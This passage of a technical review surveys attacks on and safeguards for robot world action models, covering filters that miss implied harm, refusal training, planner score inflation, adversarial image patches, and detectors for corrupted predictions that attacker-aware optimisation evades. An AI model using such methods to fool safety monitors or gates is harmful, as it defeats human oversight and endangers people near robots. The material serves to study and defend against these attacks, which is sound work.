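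All six policies moved without a task despite a written rule against it. Three of them, including Fast-WAM, completed more unrequested tasks with the rule than without it. The policies had learned to treat text as a description of a task, so they did not treat the added text as a rule about when to act.

### Filters that read the instruction

A developer can instead put a filter between the user and the robot. The earlier version of the JailWAM paper tested one, but the revised version leaves the test out. In that test, 91.5% of the malicious instructions succeeded without the filter, and few succeeded with it. The filter also blocked 4.0% of harmless instructions, which could be a nuisance in a busy home.

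JailWAM's instructions describe dangerous motion openly, which makes them relatively easy to catch. Karne and Balaji tested three filters built for chatbots on harmful reasons that ranged from implied to blunt:

| Filter | Harm implied | Harm stated as fact | Harm announced bluntly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 6% | 33% | 92% |
| WildGuard | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 2% | 94% |

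The figures are the share of harmful instructions that each filter flagged. Human readers recognised the harm in 82% of the implied cases, so the requests were not simply ambiguous. When the harm was implied, π0.5 completed the task without any alarm in 87% to 95% of trials, depending on the filter.

Adjusting the filters for robot instructions stopped more of the implied-harm trials, but only by blocking more harmless requests too. At a setting that blocked 1% to 3% of harmless requests, 50% to 90% of the implied-harm trials still got through. Most filters had to block about 10% of harmless requests before fewer than half of those trials got through. The study covers 51 reasons in one simulated kitchen, so the exact rates may differ elsewhere.

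A text filter also lacks information about the scene. Putting a power bank on a tray is harmless, but putting it on a hob could start a fire, and the instruction "put it over there" could mean either. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave a vision-language model both the instruction and the camera image and let it stop the robot. On average, the model caught 77% of unsafe tasks and wrongly stopped 10% of safe ones. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in the test but none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away valuables. Given only the text, the same model caught more hazards but also stopped more safe tasks.

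### Teaching a policy to refuse

HazardArena consists of pairs of tasks that need the same movements but differ in whether the result is safe. Chen and colleagues trained four VLAs on the safe tasks only. As the VLAs got better at these, they also got better at the dangerous versions. After training, π0 completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones in simulation.

The share of dangerous tasks completed understates the problem, because a clumsy robot can fail at the last moment. The team therefore also recorded when a robot reached a point where harm was imminent. π0 reached that point in 61% of dangerous trials. A low score in JailWAM can be misleading too, because it can reflect a policy that ignores text.

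The team then added an equal number of examples of refusal, in which the robot starts moving towards the objects but returns to a safe position before the critical moment. π0's completion rate for dangerous tasks fell from 33% to 4%, and it still completed 36% of the safe ones. The team repeated the test on a real Franka arm, using safe stand-ins such as a soft mannequin in place of a baby. Averaged over five groups of tasks, completion of dangerous tasks fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while completion of safe tasks changed little, from 46.0% to 47.4%.

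In simulation, the remaining failures occurred mostly in pairs of tasks that looked and sounded almost alike, such as handing a baby a safe object or an unsafe one. The policy had apparently learned to recognise certain objects and phrases more than the danger itself. An attacker might therefore get past this training by rewording a request. Chen and colleagues did not test the training against a search like JailWAM's.

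Jang and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained GR00T to hold still. They replaced 15% of the training instructions with empty, vague or meaningless text and paired this text with a command not to move. The trained policy completed no tasks in 1,800 trials with such text, although in two of three training runs the arm often drifted more than five centimetres. The three versions had learned to recognise missing instructions but not impossible tasks. When an instruction named an object that was not there, they still moved every time, and they completed some other task in 66% to 70% of those trials.

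Refusal training can also use the predicted future. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOSHACKLES*, trained WoG, a policy that bases its commands on a compressed description of the future, with 6,000 ordinary robot recordings and 6,000 artificial hazard scenes. For the hazards, the correct output was no movement. An additional training error applied to the predictions:

L_safe = 1 − cos(z, ẑ)

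L_hazard = max(0, cos(z, ẑ) − 0.2)

Here z describes the future in the training clip, ẑ is the model's prediction, and cos measures their similarity, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Training pulls the prediction towards the recorded future for safe clips and pushes it away from the accident for hazards.

WoG produced substantial movement in 9.67% of hazard scenes, down from 98.92%. In this offline test, the model computed commands for a single image and no robot carried them out. All movement counted as unsafe, including movement away from a person. The safe clips were real recordings and the hazards came from edited images, so the model may also have learned to detect signs of editing.

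The additional training error could also make safety monitors less effective, because a model that learns to avoid predicting accidents may give a monitor less warning when the model's commands would cause one. Developers who want a model to refuse dangerous instructions and make predictions they can inspect might do better to train it to output stop commands while still predicting the accident that the instruction would cause.

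### Stopping a task that has already begun

A person may realise that a task is dangerous only after the robot has started. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an ordinary OpenVLA-OFT policy begin a forbidden task, then handed control to a version trained not to do it. Some of these versions refused to turn on a stove when they controlled the robot from the start, but turned it on in every trial when they took over halfway. Others left the task unfinished but made the robot drop the bottle it was holding.

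Their method, SAFI, uses recordings of the forbidden task but replaces every arm command with "do not move" and keeps the gripper as it was. The policy learns from these together with ordinary recordings of permitted tasks. After a takeover, the original policy completed the forbidden task in 99.7% of simulated trials. The SAFI version completed it in 1.3%, with no recorded drops or falls, and completed 96.9% of the permitted tasks in one LIBERO suite and 93.1% in another. When the team left the permitted tasks out of training, the robot could no longer do any of them.

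Holding still is not always safe. A robot that has closed its gripper on someone's sleeve should let go, and one holding a pan over a flame should move it away. The team therefore first checked in simulation that holding still would prevent harm, and used SAFI only for tasks where it did. Each LIBERO version also learned to stop only one forbidden task, which the developers had to name in advance.

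## Planners and safety checks that trust the predicted future

A robot's software can use a predicted future in three ways. A policy may use it as one of several inputs for computing commands. A planner may predict the results of several candidate action chunks, score them and carry out the chunk with the best score. A gate, the simplest kind of safety monitor, may stop the robot if the prediction looks bad. Chen, Ji and Guo (2026) argue in *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* that a policy can withstand false predictions that cause a planner or gate relying on them to fail.

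### How reality corrects a wrong prediction

A policy gets new camera images after every chunk of actions. If a false prediction makes it reach for the wrong side of a mug, the next images show the miss, and the next chunk can correct for it. The policy does not always recover, as LingBot-VA's repeated attempts to open a microwave showed.

A planner gets less evidence about its mistakes because it carries out only one candidate and never observes what the others would have done. If the model always predicts that the safest grasp on a mug will cause a spill, the planner will always reject that grasp, and no camera image will ever contradict the prediction. Frequent replanning solves part of the problem. The planner in *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) scores four candidates from a world action model, carries out one chunk of actions and checks the result before it plans again. Checking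 corrects errors about where the mug is, but it doesn't test the predictions for the grasps the planner rejected.

A safety gate can remove the evidence needed to check a prediction. If it stops the arm because the model predicts that the mug will fall, the mug stays on the table whether or not the prediction was right. The opposite error, letting a dangerous action chunk through, is revealed by an accident.

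### Why the best-scoring plan looks better than it is

Choosing by predicted result causes a problem even without an attacker, and even if the model's scores are right on average. Suppose a planner has four chunks for moving the mug, and each would really succeed 70% of the time. The model's score for chunk i is

s_i = v_i + e_i,

where v_i is the true success rate and e_i an error. Let the errors be independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation σ of 10 percentage points. The planner picks the highest score, which usually belongs to a chunk with a large positive error. The highest of four such errors averages 1.03σ, so the chosen chunk appears to succeed about 80% of the time. With 16 candidates the average is 1.77σ, and the chosen chunk appears to succeed about 88% of the time. Its real success rate is still 70%.

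Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that needs neither equal candidates nor normal errors. Let c be the candidate with the highest score and b the one that is truly best. Then

s_c − v_c ≥ s_c − v_b ≥ s_b − v_b.

The left-hand inequality holds because v_b is at least as large as v_c, and the right-hand one because s_c is at least as large as s_b. If the scores are right on average, s_b − v_b averages zero, so the overestimate of the chosen candidate, s_c − v_c, averages zero or more. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, states the stronger result that the average overestimate is at least as large as the average of v_b − v_c, the amount the planner loses by missing the best candidate.

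This affects any gate that uses the planner's scores. Suppose a gate requires a predicted success rate of at least 80%. In the mug example, a single chunk with a true success rate of 70% would pass 16% of the time, the highest-scoring of four such chunks would pass half the time, and the highest-scoring of 16 would pass 94% of the time. A developer who set the threshold by testing single chunks and then added a planner would weaken the gate without changing the threshold.

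The effect shrinks when the candidates' true values differ, because the choice then depends more on those values and less on the errors. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three candidates whose true values are evenly spaced. The overestimate averages 0.85σ when the values are equal, 0.54σ when they are one σ apart and 0.21σ when they are two σ apart. The effect also shrinks when the candidates share errors. If the model overrates all four chunks by the same ten points, their order does not change and the selection adds no further error. Candidates from one WAM probably share many errors, so the real figures are likely to be below 1.03σ and 1.77σ.

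### When a longer search makes the plan worse

In the mug example, selection inflates the score but doesn't harm the mug, because all the chunks are equally good. Selection does harm when the search can reach actions whose results the model predicts badly. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied this using small forward models and a planner that searches for actions leading to a goal image, without a policy to propose them. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted results come closest to the goal, samples new sequences around those, and repeats this for 30 rounds.

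One of the tasks, Wall, is to move through a door between two simulated rooms. The plan's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. At some point, the planner had a working plan for 122 of the 148 problems, but by the end it had replaced 64 of those plans with ones that failed.

The predictions gave little sign of this. The planner's own score separated working plans from failing ones with an AUC of 0.51 on Wall, about the same as guessing. The best of the other scores that used only the prediction reached 0.63, on another task. The predicted futures of failing plans looked realistic because the search had selected plans that appeared to succeed in the prediction.

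The team tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan from a long search failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the share was at most 8%. The failures on the Wall task came partly from training data in which the recorded positions did not match the images.

The remedy checks the planned actions against the predicted states. A small network estimates the total movement needed to get from one predicted state to the next, and the planner penalises any plan whose commands do not add up to that movement. On Wall, this raised success after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%. Across the models tested, it added at most 3.1% to the planning time.

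A planner can also exploit errors in a learned scorer. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), searching harder against scorers trained on preferences lowered the true result on every task except one, and it did so fastest with a scorer trained on 300 human labels. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) treats the problem mathematically. Write J(π) for how well a policy π does in reality and Ĵ(π) for how well it does according to the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, with

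J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π),

so that the model prefers the worse one. The paper proves that this is close to unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. It also derives a planning horizon within which a weaker guarantee holds, which is an argument for short plans.

### Choosing among a WAM's own samples

WAM planners usually search much less. Cosmos Policy, for example, compares only a handful of its own action chunks. *Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much choosing among chunks could raise the success rate. The study drew 16 chunks from Cosmos Policy at each of 48 moments in simulated kitchen tasks and ran every chunk from that moment's starting state. Picking at random led to success 68.9% of the time, and always picking the chunk that turned out best would have led to 79.2%. Picking by Cosmos Policy's own value estimate led to 66.7%.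 The choice affected the outcome at only six of the 48 moments, so this does not show that the estimate is worse than chance, but using it gave no improvement over a random pick.

The 79.2% figure is itself too high, for the same reason that a planner's best score is: a chunk can turn out best because the rest of the trial happened to go well. Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, therefore continued each trial several times. When they picked chunks by three outcomes and tested them on a fresh one, only 9% of the apparent gain remained. The chunks were nearly identical, typically leading to gripper positions less than half a centimetre apart after 16 steps.

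The team then created more distinct alternatives by shifting the policy's chunk a few centimetres in different directions, and trained a selector on the outcomes. The selector replaced the policy's own chunk only when it predicted that chunk would fail, and it raised success from 76.9% to 81.6%. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) also reports gains over a VLA policy from using a learned world model to choose among eight of the policy's chunks. Selection can work if the candidates differ and the scorer can tell them apart. When the candidates are nearly identical, the choice between them has little effect, whether the scorer is good or corrupted.

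### An attack on the predicted future

The attacker in the study by Chen and colleagues has full knowledge of the WAM and can alter the current camera image within a perturbation budget. The attacker cannot change the model's weights or see inside the planner or gate. All the experiments used either simulation or single predictions.

Predictions were easy to corrupt. At one budget, the latents of LingBot-VA's predicted frames changed 24.5 times as much as those of the current frame, and the decoded futures showed smeared and doubled objects. But the robot's success rate fell only slightly, from 97.8% with clean images to 96.6% with corrupted predictions, a difference of about two trials in the 143 to 190 run per condition.

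The team's explanation is that fresh camera images corrected the policy's errors. Another possibility is that LingBot-VA's commands depend only weakly on the content of its predictions, as Tang and colleagues found in two other policies. The team's third model, RynnVLA-002, generates predicted images but does not use them to compute commands. An attack on its predictions left task success at 100%, while an attack aimed directly at its commands reduced success to zero. A policy that survives corrupted predictions may therefore still be vulnerable to altered images.

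Chen and colleagues tested a planner that they built on LaDi-WM. In the original system, described in *LaDi-WM* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the policy proposes a chunk of actions, a forward model predicts the result, and the policy uses that prediction to revise the chunk. It does not compare rival candidates. The added planner draws four candidates every five steps, predicts and scores the result of each, and selects the best.

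They ran it on one LIBERO task, with 20 trials per condition. The budgets are in the paper's own units.

| Images the system received | Budget | Successful trials out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | none | 11 |
| Random noise | 0.01 | 14 |
| Attack | 0.01 | 1 |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 8 |
| Attack on both scoring and execution | 0.06 | 0 |
| Attack on scoring only | 0.06 | 12 |
| Attack on execution only | 0.06 | 0 |

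The main result is that, at the smaller budget, the planner succeeded in 5% of trials under attack, compared with 70% under random noise of the same size. Even with 20 trials, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals are 1% to 24% under attack and 48% to 85% under random noise. However, the result covers only one task, on which the planner failed nearly half the time without any interference.

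### Where the damage came from

The lower rows of the table come from a control that the team ran at six times the headline budget. When the planner scored its candidates using the altered image but the system then computed the final commands from a clean one, success was 60%, about the same as with no attack. When the scoring used the clean image and the execution step used the altered one, every trial failed.

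The damage therefore came through the execution step, and the planner's choice among candidates did not measurably contribute. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, but their abstract still contrasts a robust policy with a planner that fails. Their own control undermines that contrast, because the failure was in the LaDi-WM policy that computes the commands, and the paper describes policies as protected by feedback from the real world.

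Corrupted predictions may still have contributed. LaDi-WM's policy takes as input both the camera image and a prediction made from that image, and both pass through the same encoder, so the control cannot separate their effects. Running LaDi-WM under the same attack with the planner switched off would show whether the planner matters. Altering the predictions while leaving the image clean would isolate their effect. The experiment shows only that a small, carefully chosen change to the image can ruin LaDi-WM's performance on one task.

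The results on nearly identical chunks suggest why corrupted scoring did no harm. At worst, it could make the planner pick arbitrarily among four chunks that the policy had proposed. Yuan and colleagues report that LingBot-VA succeeded in 97.0% of trials with a single sample and 97.5% with a random pick of four. Corrupted scoring could do more harm to a planner that searches freely, because its options aren't limited to the policy's proposals.

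### A planner with no policy behind it

In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) attacked a planner of that kind, LeWorldModel. This small forward model encodes the camera image and a goal image, then searches for the actions whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Every command comes from this search. In the main test, Push-T, the system has to push a T-shaped block into a given position.

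In 300 simulated trials, the planner succeeded about 87% of the time with clean images. Changing the camera images by at most 4/255 reduced the success rate to 35.3%, while random noise twice that size did not lower it. Changing only the goal image reduced it to 32.3%. The camera images still showed the block's position correctly in that case, but this feedback could not help because the planner was pushing the block to the wrong place.

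The goal-image attack also worked on three other tasks. It worked less well on one that involved moving a cube, where the success rate fell from 70.0% to 53.6%. In 73% of those trials, the cube was already close enough to its goal at the start.

The attack on LeWorldModel is better evidence than the LaDi-WM experiment that an altered image can defeat a planner, since it covers four tasks and many more trials. The attack changes the model's representation of the present or of the goal, and the forward model may then predict correctly from a false starting point, so the result is not quite evidence about corrupted predictions. It is also limited because the attacker needs full access to the encoder and has to alter the digital image, and because LeWorldModel is far smaller than any WAM.

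### Detecting corrupted predictions

Chen and colleagues also built a detector for corrupted predictions. It adds a little noise to the predicted future and runs the WAM's own denoiser on the result. The denoiser has learned what natural futures look like, so it should make only a small correction to a natural one. A large correction suggests that the prediction was corrupted. The detector needs no clean prediction for comparison.

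In tests on eight tasks with LingBot-VA, the detector's AUC (the chance that it rates a corrupted prediction as more suspicious than a clean one) was 0.89 at a budget of 0.1 and 1.00 at budgets of 0.2 and 0.4. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 5% of clean predictions, the detector caught 62% of corrupted predictions at a budget of 0.1 and all of them at 0.2 and 0.4.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is high for a gate that checks every chunk. If a task takes 20 chunks and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

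1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

These figures also do not show that the detector would have caught the attack on LaDi-WM, which used a different model and a budget ten times smaller than any in the detection test.

The team then let the attacker take the detector into account. As the attacker put more weight on avoiding detection, the corruption of the prediction fell from 0.279 to 0.156 and then to 0.064, on a scale where 0 means no change in direction. The detector's AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.31 and then to 0.06. At an AUC of 0.31, the corrupted predictions usually looked less suspicious than clean ones, and the attacker still had more than half of the original corruption. This weakens the paper's conclusion that the defence holds because evading it means giving up corruption, though nobody has measured whether the remaining corruption is enough to mislead a planner. At an AUC near zero, the corrupted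 predictions look unusually clean, so a detector that flagged unusually clean predictions as well as suspicious ones might catch some of them, at least until an attacker allowed for that too.

LeWorldModel has a different check, called surprise, which compares each predicted state with the next one the camera shows. When set to raise false alarms on 5% of clean clips, it caught every clip in which Bhosikar and colleagues had altered a single frame. When they altered all the frames consistently by up to 4/255, it caught only 57% of the clips, because a prediction that starts from one false image can closely match the next false image. It could not detect the altered goal image, because the model never predicts the goal.

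### Attacks that cause needless stops

If a gate stops the robot whenever a prediction looks corrupted, an attacker who only wants to stop the robot can corrupt the prediction without making it show anything in particular. Chen and colleagues measured this with a gate based on their denoiser check, using effective success, which counts a task only if the gate lets the robot complete it. The attack lowered effective success by 18 to 39 percentage points, depending on how many false alarms the gate's threshold allowed. If the robot would otherwise succeed in 97.8% of trials, the attack stops about 18% to 40% of the successful ones.

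These figures come from 179 samples and replace those from an early three-sample pilot, which had suggested a near-total collapse. The gate's AUC also fell, from 1.00 in the pilot to 0.771 in the larger test. The team calculated the loss from the gate's decisions and did not run the gate in a closed loop, so the experiment does not show what the robot would have done after a stop.

Making a gate approve a dangerous action seems harder, because the prediction must show a particular false future. When the team tried to turn LingBot-VA's prediction into a different scene, a verifier accepted none of eight attempts. It accepted all five attempts that kept the scene and changed only the task. The second result is more worrying for a gate, because a mug staying on the table and a mug falling off it are futures of the same scene.

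Needless stops can themselves be dangerous, and people may switch off a gate that keeps interrupting their work. But a less sensitive gate may miss real hazards. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) studied attacks that use false safety warnings to halt robots controlled by language models. It tested seven defences based on written instructions across four models, and every defence that reduced needless stops also weakened the response to real hazards.

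An alarm could instead make the robot discard the prediction and continue slowly with its policy alone. That might have worked for LingBot-VA, but not for LaDi-WM, whose execution step failed on the altered image even when the planner scored its candidates correctly. The survey *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) recommends that a gate should check the whole candidate trajectory, not just the next action, and apply its rules to a trustworthy estimate of the world. An estimate from the same camera and encoder as the policy is not trustworthy, because one altered image can cause errors in both the gate and the policy.

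## Small changes to the camera image that change what the robot does

A WAM bases both its predictions and its commands on the camera image, so an attacker who can alter the image may be able to change both. Learning to predict might offer some protection, because a network that has learned from millions of videos how objects slide and fall could respond to the mug and ignore a faint pattern laid over the picture. BadWAM, by Li and colleagues, notes that people often regard the link between a WAM's predictions and its actions as a source of robustness, and tests that belief experimentally.

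### Three designs under the same attack

The attacker in BadWAM intercepts each digital image between the camera and the model, changes its pixel values within a budget of about 8/255, and passes it on. They can also send images to the model and read the commands it returns, but they cannot see the model's internal workings or change the instruction, the robot or the scene.

The team attacked the standard, joint and prediction-first versions of Fast-WAM in simulation. The standard version, which the paper calls "action-only", generates no future at run time. The LIBERO results cover 40 tasks and the RoboTwin results 50, with 20 trials per task. The table gives success rates in percent.

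| Version | LIBERO, unaltered | LIBERO, random noise | LIBERO, attack | RoboTwin, unaltered | RoboTwin, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-only | 96.5 | – | 43.1 | 92.1 | 84.4 |
| Joint | 98.1 | 71.0 | 61.5 | 93.3 | 86.0 |
| Prediction-first | 98.4 | 75.2 | 66.1 | 92.9 | 75.4 |

Predicting the future at run time did not consistently reduce the losses. On LIBERO, the two versions that generate a future lost less than the one that does not, but on RoboTwin the prediction-first version lost 17.5 points, more than twice as much as either of the others. Success on some tasks was also much lower than the averages suggest. Under attack, the action-only version succeeded in a quarter of trials or fewer on 17 of the 40 LIBERO tasks.

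The failures often developed slowly. In one recorded trial, the robot began the task normally, then drifted off course, knocked over nearby objects and failed to grasp the second item it was supposed to move.

Much of the damage did not depend on the attacker's skill. Random noise within the same budget was enough to lower the joint version's success from 98.1% to 71.0%. Noise alone therefore accounts for

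(98.1 − 71.0) / (98.1 − 61.5) ≈ 0.74

of the joint version's fall, and the same calculation gives 0.72 for the prediction-first version. Roughly three quarters of the damage reflects a general fragility to noisy images, and the attack itself added about nine points. For comparison, the team also tried an attacker with full access to the model. Success then fell to 49.2% for the joint version and 52.8% for the prediction-first version, and noise would still account for about half of the fall.

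The noise figures also weaken Li and colleagues' finding that alterations computed on one version work almost as well on another, within 2.0 to 4.7 points of a direct attack. Random noise works on every version, and alterations computed on the joint version left the prediction-first version with 70.8% success, only 4.4 points below the result for noise.

The attack's effect depends heavily on its budget. In one variant, the robot's success rate stayed near 97% at a budget of roughly 1/255 and fell to zero at roughly 26/255. The attacker also has to compute a new alteration for every chunk, which took between 2.6 and 31 seconds in the team's unoptimised software. A simulation can be paused for that long, but a working robot would have moved on. On RoboTwin, an ordinary accident can do more damage than this attack did. *M-WAM* (2026) reports that raising the camera by five centimetres lowered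 the scores of Fast-WAM and other baseline policies there by 39 to 57 points.

### One change for every image

SteerTrace, by Dai and colleagues, avoids the delay by preparing one faint pattern for each model in advance and adding it to every frame from every camera, whatever the task. The size of the change is limited to 4/255, half of BadWAM's limit. But the attacker needs full access to the model, images from its training data and control of the digital camera feed. All the tests were in simulation.

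The table gives success rates in percent for the eight WAMs. The LIBERO figures are averages over its four suites. The last column gives results from the team's tracing experiments.

| Model | Commands read the predicted future | Unaltered | Random noise | SteerTrace | Share of effect removed by a clean future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LIBERO** | | | | | |
| Fast-WAM | No | 96.5 | 78.8 | 0 | – |
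| Fast-WAM, joint | Yes | 98.5 | 87.8 | 0 | 64 |
| Faster-WAM | Yes | 97.8 | 88.5 | 0 | 81 |
| LingBot-VA | Yes | 97.0 | – | 5.8 | 83 |
| **RoboTwin** | | | | | |
| OpenWAM, mutual | Yes | 91.0 | 91.5 | 1.0 | 61 |
| OpenWAM, action-sees-video | Yes | 93.5 | 93.5 | 2.0 | 94 |
| OpenWAM, video-sees-action | No | 89.0 | 85.5 | 0.5 | – |
| OpenWAM, isolated | No | 87.0 | 86.5 | 0 | – |

LingBot-VA was the most resistant, with a success rate between 2% and 11% depending on the suite. None of the other seven models exceeded 2% on either benchmark.

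General fragility explains only a small part of this result. Noise of the same size accounts for roughly a tenth to a fifth of the fall in success on LIBERO, and very little of it on RoboTwin. The effect of noise also varied by task. Fast-WAM's success fell from 94% to 52% on LIBERO's long tasks but only from 99% to 95% on the Object suite.

Dai and colleagues also ran BadWAM at the smaller budget, where it was no more effective than noise. Fast-WAM succeeded in 81.5% of LIBERO trials under BadWAM and 78.8% under noise. SteerTrace's greater access explains part of the difference between the two attacks, but probably not all of it, because BadWAM's own full-access comparison left about half the trials successful at twice the budget.

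Across 200 simulated starting scenes, a single chunk of altered commands left the joint version's gripper an average of 27 centimetres from where it would otherwise have finished, which is enough to carry a mug well past the edge of a table. The success rates do not show how many of the failures were dangerous.

### How the error reaches the commands

Dai and colleagues then traced the error inside each model. They ran each model twice from the same random starting noise, once with the clean image and once with the altered one. For the five models whose commands read the predicted future, they repeated the altered run but had the command tokens read the future predicted in the clean run. If the commands returned to normal, the error must have travelled through the predicted future.

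Let T be how far the altered image shifts the commands in the direction of the attack, and T′ the shift that remains after the swap. The share of the effect removed is

R = 1 − T′/T.

In these five models, replacing the corrupted future with a clean one removed 61% to 94% of the effect. The reverse test, inserting only the corrupted future into an otherwise clean run, reproduced 90% of the effect in OpenWAM's action-sees-video mode but only 24% in its mutual mode.

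In the mutual mode, more of the error came directly from the current image. Restoring that image's tokens removed 76% of the effect, compared with 10% in the action-sees-video mode. A model's shares can add up to more than 100% because part of the effect depends on both routes at once.

The three models that choose commands without using a predicted future failed just as completely, so prediction is only one way the error reaches the commands. A developer cannot remove the weakness just by skipping prediction at run time, as Fast-WAM does.

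These results are compatible with those of Tang and colleagues, who found that blending random noise into the predicted future hardly changed the commands of two other policies. A policy can ignore most errors in its prediction and still respond strongly to a few particular ones, and an attacker chooses errors deliberately. Tests with random errors therefore reveal little about the effects of an attack. The predictions themselves are also easy to damage. Shen, Cui and Yang (2026), in *BadWorld*, found that barely visible changes to a starting image could severely degrade the video from several world models, although they tested no robot tasks.

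The team also traced the effect to individual units in the network. In six of the eight models, resetting 1,024 units (0.36% of those in the layers examined) to their clean values removed 72% to 96% of the effect. Resetting the same number of random units removed at most 4%. The same small set mattered in every task, which helps explain why one fixed pattern works for all of them.

The largest changes inside the network, where someone might look for signs of an attack, were mostly harmless. The team separated the internal change into independent directions and ranked them by size. The largest direction accounted for 41% to 66% of the change, but alone it reproduced at most 7% of the effect on the commands. The next fifteen directions accounted for only 11% to 18% of the change, but removing them cancelled at least 96% of the effect in seven models.

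Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PASA-KV*, reached a similar conclusion about Fast-WAM by a different method. They attacked each of its 30 video layers in turn and measured two kinds of internal change. The correlation between the size of the change and the damage was only 0.32 for one kind and 0.53 for the other. A large disturbance does no harm if the model doesn't use the disturbed information to produce commands.

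None of this is yet a defence. Resetting a unit to its clean value requires the clean image, which a robot under attack does not have. A safety monitor also cannot rely on the prediction alone, because BadWAM and SteerTrace both show that a predicted future can look close to normal while the robot does something else.

### Patches that cover a small part of the image

BadWAM and SteerTrace change the whole image slightly. Another kind of attack replaces a small area of the image with a patch. People can see the patch, but an attacker might be able to print one and leave it in the room.

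*TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a patch that covers about 6.5% of the model's input. The attacker knows much less than the one in SteerTrace. The attacker needs a few public demonstration images, the public image encoder that the target uses, and knowledge of how the model prepares its camera images, but no access to the rest of the model. Many WAMs use the same few encoders, so one patch can work against several WAMs.

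The adversarial patch cut Fast-WAM's success rate from 97.7% to zero on LIBERO and from 90.9% to zero on RoboTwin. A random patch of the same size in the same place left success at 81.5% and 79.2%. The adversarial patch also cut success to between 1% and 2% for two versions of DreamWAM, and to 10.6% for the hybrid model Motus. One of the DreamWAM versions does not use generated future frames to choose its actions, which supports SteerTrace's conclusion that an attack can work without the predicted future.

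A patch in one corner of the camera image can ruin the whole task because the encoder's attention layer spreads its effect. In the encoder's compressed image, 79% of the change lay outside the area of the patch, compared with about 1% for a random patch. The distortion was also nearly the same in every scene, so a patch prepared for one task worked on the others.

Closed-loop control gave little protection while the patch stayed in view, because every new image contained it. When Lu and colleagues removed the patch partway through a trial, the gripper commands began to recover at the next decision. Some tasks then succeeded, but objects the robot had already dropped or misplaced could stay where they were.

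The attack depends heavily on the patch's position. With the same patch in another corner of the image, Fast-WAM succeeded in 93.5% to 95.0% of trials, about the same as with a random patch. An attacker who controls the digital feed can keep the patch in the right place, but a sticker on a table would shift in the image whenever someone bumped the camera, and it would shift constantly in the view of a camera on the robot's wrist.

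Models can differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to the PASA-KV patch of Wu and colleagues. The attacker has full access to each model and prepares a separate patch for it. On LIBERO's long tasks, the patch cut Fast-WAM's success rate from 92.4% to zero, but LingBot-VA's fell only to 87.2% and Cosmos Policy's only from 96.8% to 89.2%. Six other attack methods that the team adapted did no better against LingBot-VA and Cosmos Policy.

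A model that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to others, as LingBot-VA and Cosmos Policy were on the same long tasks. LingBot-VA succeeded in 4% of trials under SteerTrace. Cosmos Policy's success rate fell to 10% when Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, placed a larger patch in the simulated scene.

### Are VLAs any more vulnerable?

Liu, Lin and colleagues also provide the most direct comparison between WAMs and VLAs. They designed a patch using only Fast-WAM, then tested it unchanged on two other WAMs and two VLAs. The patch looks like a printed square, 25 centimetres wide, and lies under an object the robot has to handle. The simulator draws it as part of the scene, so its apparent shape changes with the camera angle and objects can hide it. The table gives average success rates in percent over the four LIBERO suites, with 400 trials per condition.

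| Policy | Type | No patch | Random patch | Designed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | WAM | 95.5 | 62.3 | 32.5 |
| LaWAM | WAM | 99.0 | 92.3 | 36.8 |
| Cosmos Policy | WAM | 98.5 | 86.0 | 38.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | VLA | 96.3 | 87.5 | 50.0 |
| π0 | VLA | 93.0 | 76.3 | 26.0 |

LaWAM and Cosmos Policy, which were not used to design the patch, averaged 37.8%, and the two VLAs averaged 38.0%. The most and least resistant policies are both VLAs, so the type of policy did not determine the result. A second version of the patch gave similar figures.

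Studies that tested only VLAs also report severe failures when image changes stay within the limits used in SteerTrace and BadWAM. In *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), changes of at most 4/255 substantially raised failure rates, and at 8/255 the policies nearly collapsed on several suites. *FreezeVLA* (2025), which tested three VLAs including OpenVLA and π0, describes image changes of at most 4/255 that make a VLA stop acting.

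Attacks on VLAs also need to be compared with random noise. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a patch that raised OpenVLA's failure rate on LIBERO to about 75 points above the rate with no patch and 53 points above the rate with a random-noise patch. Random noise accounts for less than a third of the damage. This share is not directly comparable to the three quarters in BadWAM, where the attacker changed the whole image and had less access to the model.

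Patches designed for one type of policy do not always work on the other. Lu and colleagues tested two patches on Fast-WAM that had been made for VLAs with other researchers' methods. Fast-WAM still succeeded in about 76% of trials, only five or six percentage points less than with a random patch. However, a patch that Liu, Lin and colleagues designed on Fast-WAM worked well on VLAs. The two experiments used different methods, patch sizes and positions, any of which could explain the difference.

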